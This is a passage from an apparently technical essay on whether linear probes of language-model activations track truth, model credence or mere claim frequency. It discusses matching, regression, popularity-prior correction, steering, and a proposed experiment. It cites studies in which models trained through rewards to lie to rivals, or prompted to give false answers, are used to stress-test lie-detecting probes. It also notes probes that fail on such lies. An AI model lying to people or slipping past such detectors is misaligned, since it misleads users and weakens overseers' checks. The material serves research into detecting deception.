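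The easiest way to match entity popularity is to use every subject in one true and one false statement, as in "Rabat is in Morocco" and "Rabat is in Tunisia". This doesn't match claim frequency. To do that, a researcher would need falsehoods that are asserted in the training text as often as the truths. For well-known facts, those would be popular myths. The researcher would also need an open training corpus to count how often each claim is made.

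Even on a matched set, a probe's scores can keep rising with frequency. Marks and Tegmark describe how this depends on the type of probe. Imagine activations with only two numbers. True claims add (1, 0) and false ones subtract it, while common claims add (0.6, 0.8) and rare ones subtract that. On a matched set, the difference between the average true and average false activation is (2, 0), so a probe built from it looks only at the first number:

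| Claim | Activation | Score using (1, 0) | Score using (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and common | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| True and rare | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| False and common | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| False and rare | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | −0.8 |

Logistic regression tends towards the weights in the last column, which separate the claims by the widest margin and give scores that don't vary with frequency. Marks and Tegmark consider this a weakness, because the direction it finds is no longer the direction of truth. They found that directions computed from the difference between averages had more influence on what a model wrote. The last column is a good result for a probe for ground truth. Whether it is also good for a credence probe depends on why common claims score higher in the third column. If the model believes them more firmly, logistic regression has removed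 a real difference in credence.

Matching is most useful for testing whether a probe for ground truth can use any signal besides popularity. The correct answers and associated errors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* were already close to matched, since both mostly concerned popular subjects, and probes still separated them somewhat better than chance. But a matched test is a poor guide to how a probe will perform on ordinary facts, where popularity may be a useful cue.

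### Sets where truth and likelihood pull apart

Simple affirmative sentences that are true are usually also probable. Marks and Tegmark found that a sentence's truth and its log-probability under LLaMA-2-70B had a correlation of 0.85 for sentences about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. Adding "not" changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Training a probe on both affirmative and negated sentences therefore discourages it from relying on text probability, because such a probe would do well on the affirmative sentences and badly on the negated ones.

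They also built a set called "likely", with 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that end in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable, according to LLaMA-13B. Because the text is neither true nor false, a probe trained on it learns to recognise probable text. Researchers can then compare a truth probe with this one.

Training a probe on negated sentences as well removes the effects of text probability and of the close association between words such as "Paris" and "France". It doesn't remove the effect of entity popularity, since Paris is equally famous when the sentence is negated, or of common belief, since nearly everyone would accept that Paris is not in Germany. Negated sentences are appropriate whether the probe is meant to measure ground truth or credence, because unlikely wording is no reason to doubt a claim.

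In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe that had learned only text probability should have failed on both models, so the probes must have found something else in the larger one. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, though, which is a low bar.

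Researchers can also separate truth from likelihood with a prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by examples of wrong answers. The model then assigned a higher probability to a false answer to the next question than to the true one. Nine existing probes had AUROCs between 0.399 and 1.000 on this test. Two of them, trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and translations, scored 0.982 and 1.000, which supports Marks and Tegmark's method.

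But the prompt makes the false answers in this test probable, whatever the training text contained. A probe could pass the test and still give higher scores to claims that appeared thousands of times in that text.

### Regressing frequency out of the score

A researcher who can't choose the statements can correct for frequency statistically. *Popular but Wrong* (2025), a study of overconfidence and popularity, uses a common procedure. It replaces each variable with its rank, predicts the ranks from the rank of the variable to be removed, and correlates what is left over. With one variable to remove, this is equivalent to a simple formula. If r is the rank correlation between two variables, then the correlation between a probe's score and truth, after controlling for frequency, is

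[r(score, truth) − r(score, frequency) × r(truth, frequency)] / √{[1 − r(score, frequency)²] × [1 − r(truth, frequency)²]}

Suppose the probe's score correlates at 0.5 with truth and 0.6 with frequency, and truth correlates at 0.4 with frequency. The partial correlation between score and truth, controlling for frequency, is (0.5 − 0.24) / 0.733 = 0.35. Frequency accounts for part of the original correlation, but the probe can still partly separate truths from falsehoods of similar frequency.

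This regression is a good way to check whether a probe for ground truth adds anything to a frequency count, but a bad way to correct a credence probe, because it removes any belief that came from exposure, as in the earlier calculation for Rabat and Tiztoutine. If a model's credence depended only on claim frequency, a probe that measured this credence perfectly would have no variation left after the regression.

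The result also depends on which frequency the researcher measures. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often a particular name appears with how often the thing it names appears under any name. For questions that use the standard name, the count of that name typically had a near-zero or negative correlation with accuracy after controlling for the total count. The total count was still positively correlated with accuracy after controlling for the count of the name. Regressing out only the number of times "Rabat" appears could therefore leave much of the effect of exposure in place.

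Text probability is easier to obtain than a count, but removing its effect from a probe is riskier. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that the log-probabilities of a model's answers predicted errors better than any count from the training text, perhaps partly because a model gives a high probability to an answer it is confident about. If so, regressing out answer probability removes some of the model's credence along with familiarity. The paper also found that accuracy did not rise steadily with counts, since very frequent answers were often wrong. A linear correction for counts would therefore subtract too much at some counts and too little at others.

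### Dividing out a popularity prior

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, correct the probabilities that models give to multiple-choice answers, not the scores of a probe, but the same idea could apply to either. They treat the probability p of each option as the product of a belief φ that is free of popularity and a prior π that rises with it. Dividing by the prior should then recover the belief:

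φ ∝ p / π

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

To test this, Abdallah and colleagues took 12,210 questions from four existing collections. They had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each question and measured the popularity of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. They chose the wrong options in six ways and gave the questions to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The correlation in the table is between answering correctly and the popularity of the option the model chose. All figures are averages over the models and the four collections.

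| Wrong options | Correlation | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | −0.288 | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | −0.879 | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Three of decreasing popularity, all more popular than the right answer | −0.754 | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| One very popular and two of medium popularity | −0.570 | 40.1% | 55.9% |
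| Three less popular than the right answer | +0.193 | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| One very popular and two unpopular, where "None of the above" is right | −0.475 | 14.5% | 25.9% |

Much of the −0.879 correlation comes from how the questions were put together, so it is weaker evidence that popularity misleads models than it appears. If the right option always has a popularity of 0.3 and the wrong ones always have 0.9, the correlation is −1 even for a model that picks at random, because every correct choice has a popularity of 0.3 and every error has 0.9.

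The same problem affects two other results. Abdallah and colleagues took questions that five models had answered correctly without seeing any options, and asked them again with the three most popular wrong options alongside the right answer. When the models got a question wrong, they chose something more popular than the right answer 99.8% of the time. This was almost guaranteed, because every wrong option was more popular than the right answer. On one of the four collections, the models' most popular choices were right less than 4% of the time, although their average confidence in those choices was about 52%. The low accuracy is also largely a result of the design, because the right answer was always the least popular option.

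Accuracy is better evidence, because it could have risen or fallen. If models were drawn to popular answers, they should do worse with popular wrong options and better with obscure ones. Average accuracy barely changed. It was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% with the most popular ones and 43.3% with less popular ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some very famous wrong options were easy to rule out because they had little to do with the question. This might have cancelled out a real attraction to popular answers, but the averages can't show whether it did.

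Abdallah and colleagues also point out that 29% of the errors with popular wrong options were on questions the same model answered correctly when the wrong options were less popular. This shows that lack of knowledge wasn't the only reason for the errors, but changes in the other direction were about as common. Averaged over the four collections, models moved from wrong to right on 16.4% of all questions when obscure wrong options replaced popular ones. Since accuracy was 0.5 percentage points lower with the obscure options, the models must have moved from right to wrong on about 16.9%.

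The commercial models in the study provide clearer evidence of a popularity effect. On 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% with the most popular ones and 67.3% with less popular ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. Both models scored about 6 or 7 points lower with the most popular wrong options than with random ones.

The correction's large gains also call for caution. When the right answer is always the least popular option, a program can score 100% by always picking that option, without reading the question. The correction uses the right answers to a tenth of the questions to estimate how strongly to penalise popularity, so it can learn something close to this rule. The 32-point gain in the second row of the table is therefore weak evidence that the correction recovers what a model believes.

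The 7-point gain with random wrong options is more informative, because those options weren't chosen for their popularity. But the right answers in these collections were mostly obscure, with median popularities between 0.09 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so favoring less popular options was a good strategy even when the wrong options were random.

In the paper's worked example, a model gives 40% to a wrong option with a popularity of 0.92 and 20% to the right option, which has a popularity of 0.35. The correction changes these probabilities to 23% and 28%, so the model's answer becomes the right one. However, the calculation for an individual question uses only popularities and probabilities, so it would have turned a correct answer into an error if the popular option had been right.

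### When is the popular answer more likely to be right?

Whether removing popularity brings an answer closer to the truth depends on how often popular answers are right. Suppose a question has two options, and all the evidence except popularity favours the less popular one by 1.5 to 1. If popular options are right 70% of the time in questions of this kind, the odds for the popular option are

(0.7 / 0.3) × (1 / 1.5) = 1.56, a probability of 0.61

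If popular options are right only 30% of the time, the odds are

(0.3 / 0.7) × (1 / 1.5) = 0.29, a probability of 0.22

Dividing out popularity removes the first factor in each line, which leaves the popular option with odds of 1 to 1.5, or a probability of 0.40, in both cases. The corrected model therefore chooses the less popular option in both. That choice is right only 39% of the time where popular options are usually right, and 78% of the time where they are usually wrong. In the second case, 0.40 is still too high a probability for the popular option.

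So 0.40 is the correct probability only if popular and unpopular options are right equally often. Otherwise, a researcher who wants to know which option is true should replace the popularity prior, not just remove it. For example, if popular options were right 70% of the time in the model's training questions but are right 30% of the time in the new ones, the researcher can divide the model's odds for a popular option by 7/3 and multiply them by 3/7. This turns 0.61 into the correct 0.22.

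*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that correct options consistently appear more often in large bodies of text than incorrect ones, so popularity would be a useful cue for choosing between them. Abdallah and colleagues, however, built questions where popularity was misleading. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions on which models chose between two scientists and made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. A fixed penalty for fame, tuned on Abdallah and colleagues' questions, might do more harm than good on the questions about scientists.

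None of this justifies dividing popularity out of a credence. If a model is 61% sure of the popular option, a credence probe should report 0.61, whether or not popularity was good evidence. The 0.40 figure is the credence the model would have if it ignored popularity. It might help a developer find out how much popularity influences the model, but it would be wrong to call it the model's belief.

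If a probe is meant to measure justified credence, whether to remove the effect of frequency depends on the claim. A researcher should keep the effect of a city's fame when the claim is about the city's size, as with San Diego and San Antonio, but remove it when the claim is about which country the city is in.

### What can settle a probe's target?

After matching or correcting for frequency, a researcher still has to find out what the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Dylan Jayabahu, September 2026) explains why high accuracy on ordinary examples can't answer this. In its experiments, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and plays a game in which it should tell the bit to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. A researcher trains a probe on the conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same. The training labels are therefore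 identical whether the researcher wants the probe to detect the true bit or the required answer, and neither more data of this kind nor a better fit would show which one it detects.

The two possible targets differ only in conversations with rivals, where they are always opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit there has an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. Jayabahu obtained the 0.006 from the final layer of Gemma-2-9B models that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not show that the models had stopped representing the truth.

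Those probes also had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu can't say how much of the improvement came from the conflicting cases. The prompt stated the bit outright, so the probes may have been reading a retained copy of it. In another experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every ally conversation in the test set correctly, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

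Ordinary facts create the same ambiguity for exposure. The true statements in a typical probe's training set are also the ones the model believes and the ones its own training text asserts most often. To separate truth, belief and exposure, a researcher needs statements on which they disagree. Myths that the model believes separate truth from both belief and exposure. Exposure can be separated from belief using claims that appear often in the model's training text but that it rejects, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, or claims that it believes after a single mention.

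The labels on these statements then determine what the probe learns. Labelling a believed myth "false" pushes the probe towards ground truth, while labelling it "true", because the model believes it, pushes the probe towards credence. The two schemes give the same labels to statements where truth and belief agree.

A set of conflicting cases can rule out particular things a probe might be tracking, but it can't guarantee that only the intended one remains. In von Klinski and colleagues' study, the two probes that did so well when false answers were more probable had AUROCs of only 0.070 and 0.105 on another test, in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. For example, a model asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets would write either "(13)" or "[11]", and the probes gave higher scores to the wrong answer in the right brackets. They had been tracking compliance with instructions,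 which their training examples didn't separate from truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on extra questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on all three tests for confounds, which covered likelihood, compliance and agreement with a character's stated beliefs. But they had designed the training examples to separate truth from such properties, and other confounds may remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an older probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when the researchers told the model to play characters such as a conspiracy theorist and inserted true and false answers into the conversation.

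*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) adds a dataset that separates what is true from what the user expects. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on this dataset and on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. That fits Jayabahu's argument, since the probe had to rely on something that still worked when the simpler cues conflicted.

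### Steering as a test of belief

Researchers can also check whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads, the parallel components in each layer that move information between words.

In large models, the probes separated truths from falsehoods well, which meets the accuracy criterion. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction (steering) reliably changed the models' behaviour, which meets the use criterion. Probes trained on diverse data did well on uniformity because they found directions consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results support attributing beliefs to language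 models on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

This makes it more likely that probes can find something belief-like, but they may still be detecting exposure frequency. A direction that represented familiarity might also change what a model writes, and the moderate coherence is consistent with the probes responding partly to familiar names.

How well a direction identifies the truth can also differ from how well it steers behaviour. When Jayabahu steered the Gemma models that always lied to rivals, the direction that identified the true bit perfectly made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. In a version of Gemma that was instead instructed to lie, the direction from the probe trained only on allies identified the truth less accurately but had a stronger effect on behaviour at the layer tested. A direction can therefore contain information even if steering with it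 doesn't change behaviour, and a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the direction represents belief.

Steering could help a researcher decide whether to remove frequency from a particular probe. The researcher would split the probe's direction into the part that frequency predicts and the remainder, then steer the model along each separately. If steering along the frequency-related part changed how the model bet on a claim, removing that part would probably discard some information about the model's credence. If it only made the model mention the topic more often, that part would look more like familiarity.

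### A proposed experiment

None of the methods above separates how often a model reads a claim from how many independent sources the claim comes from. An experiment could do this by separately varying whether a claim is true, how many documents assert it, and how many independent sources those documents come from.

The researchers would choose 200 real but obscure questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, on which the model's credence in the right answer is only about 0.6. For half of the questions, new training documents would assert the right answer, and for the other half the wrong one. Each claim would appear in either 500 or 5,000 documents, which would trace back to either one source or five. That makes eight groups of 25 claims and 550,000 documents in total. Judging by Slocum and colleagues' results, 5,000 documents per claim should be enough to change some beliefs.

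A source might be a surveyor who visited a town. In the one-source groups, every document would credit the same surveyor, while in the five-source groups the documents would be split equally among five surveyors who had worked separately. Every document would be worded differently, because otherwise the groups with more sources might also have more varied text. Documents about other claims would show that separate surveyors sometimes disagree, while reports based on the same survey never do. Without such examples, the model might be unable to learn that the number of surveyors matters.

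Suppose an assertion by one surveyor has a likelihood ratio of 2. For a rational reader who started where the model did, one source would raise the credence in a true claim from 0.60 to 0.75, and five would raise it to 0.98. For a false claim, one source would raise the credence from 0.40 to 0.57, and five would raise it to 0.96. Going from 500 to 5,000 documents would make no difference.

The researchers would add another 50 claims, half of them true, and 5,000 documents denying each one. These documents would increase the model's exposure to a claim while giving it reasons to disbelieve that claim. The table shows how a probe's score should respond under each account of what it measures.

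| What the probe measures | The claim is true instead of false | 5,000 documents instead of 500 | Five sources instead of one | 5,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
| Familiarity | Little or no change | Rises | No change | Rises |
| The credence of a model that weighs sources | Rises | No change | Rises | Falls |
| The credence of a model that counts documents | Rises | Rises | No change | Falls |
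| The credence that the text justifies | Rises | No change | Rises | Falls |

If a model weighs sources, a probe for its credence should give the same scores as a probe for justified credence, so the scores alone can't show which of the two a probe measures. The researchers would also need to measure the model's credences through its decisions, as Smolin and Wilder did. If the decisions depended on the number of documents but the scores depended on the number of sources, the probe would be measuring what the model should have believed.

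Training can also change how a model represents truth, as happened with the historical characters. The researchers should therefore report results from a probe trained before the model is trained on the new documents and from one retrained afterwards, as Jayabahu recommends. They should also compare scores between groups rather than rely on absolute values. Sturgeon and colleagues reported differences because they found that a change of format shifted their probe's scores without changing the direction that separated true from false.

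The researchers could also use the model's decisions to determine how much of the frequency effect to remove from a credence probe. If adding documents raised the probe's scores and changed the decisions to match, they should leave the effect in, even though a rational reader would have ignored the extra documents. If the scores rose but the decisions stayed the same, the increase would be measurement error, and they could subtract it.
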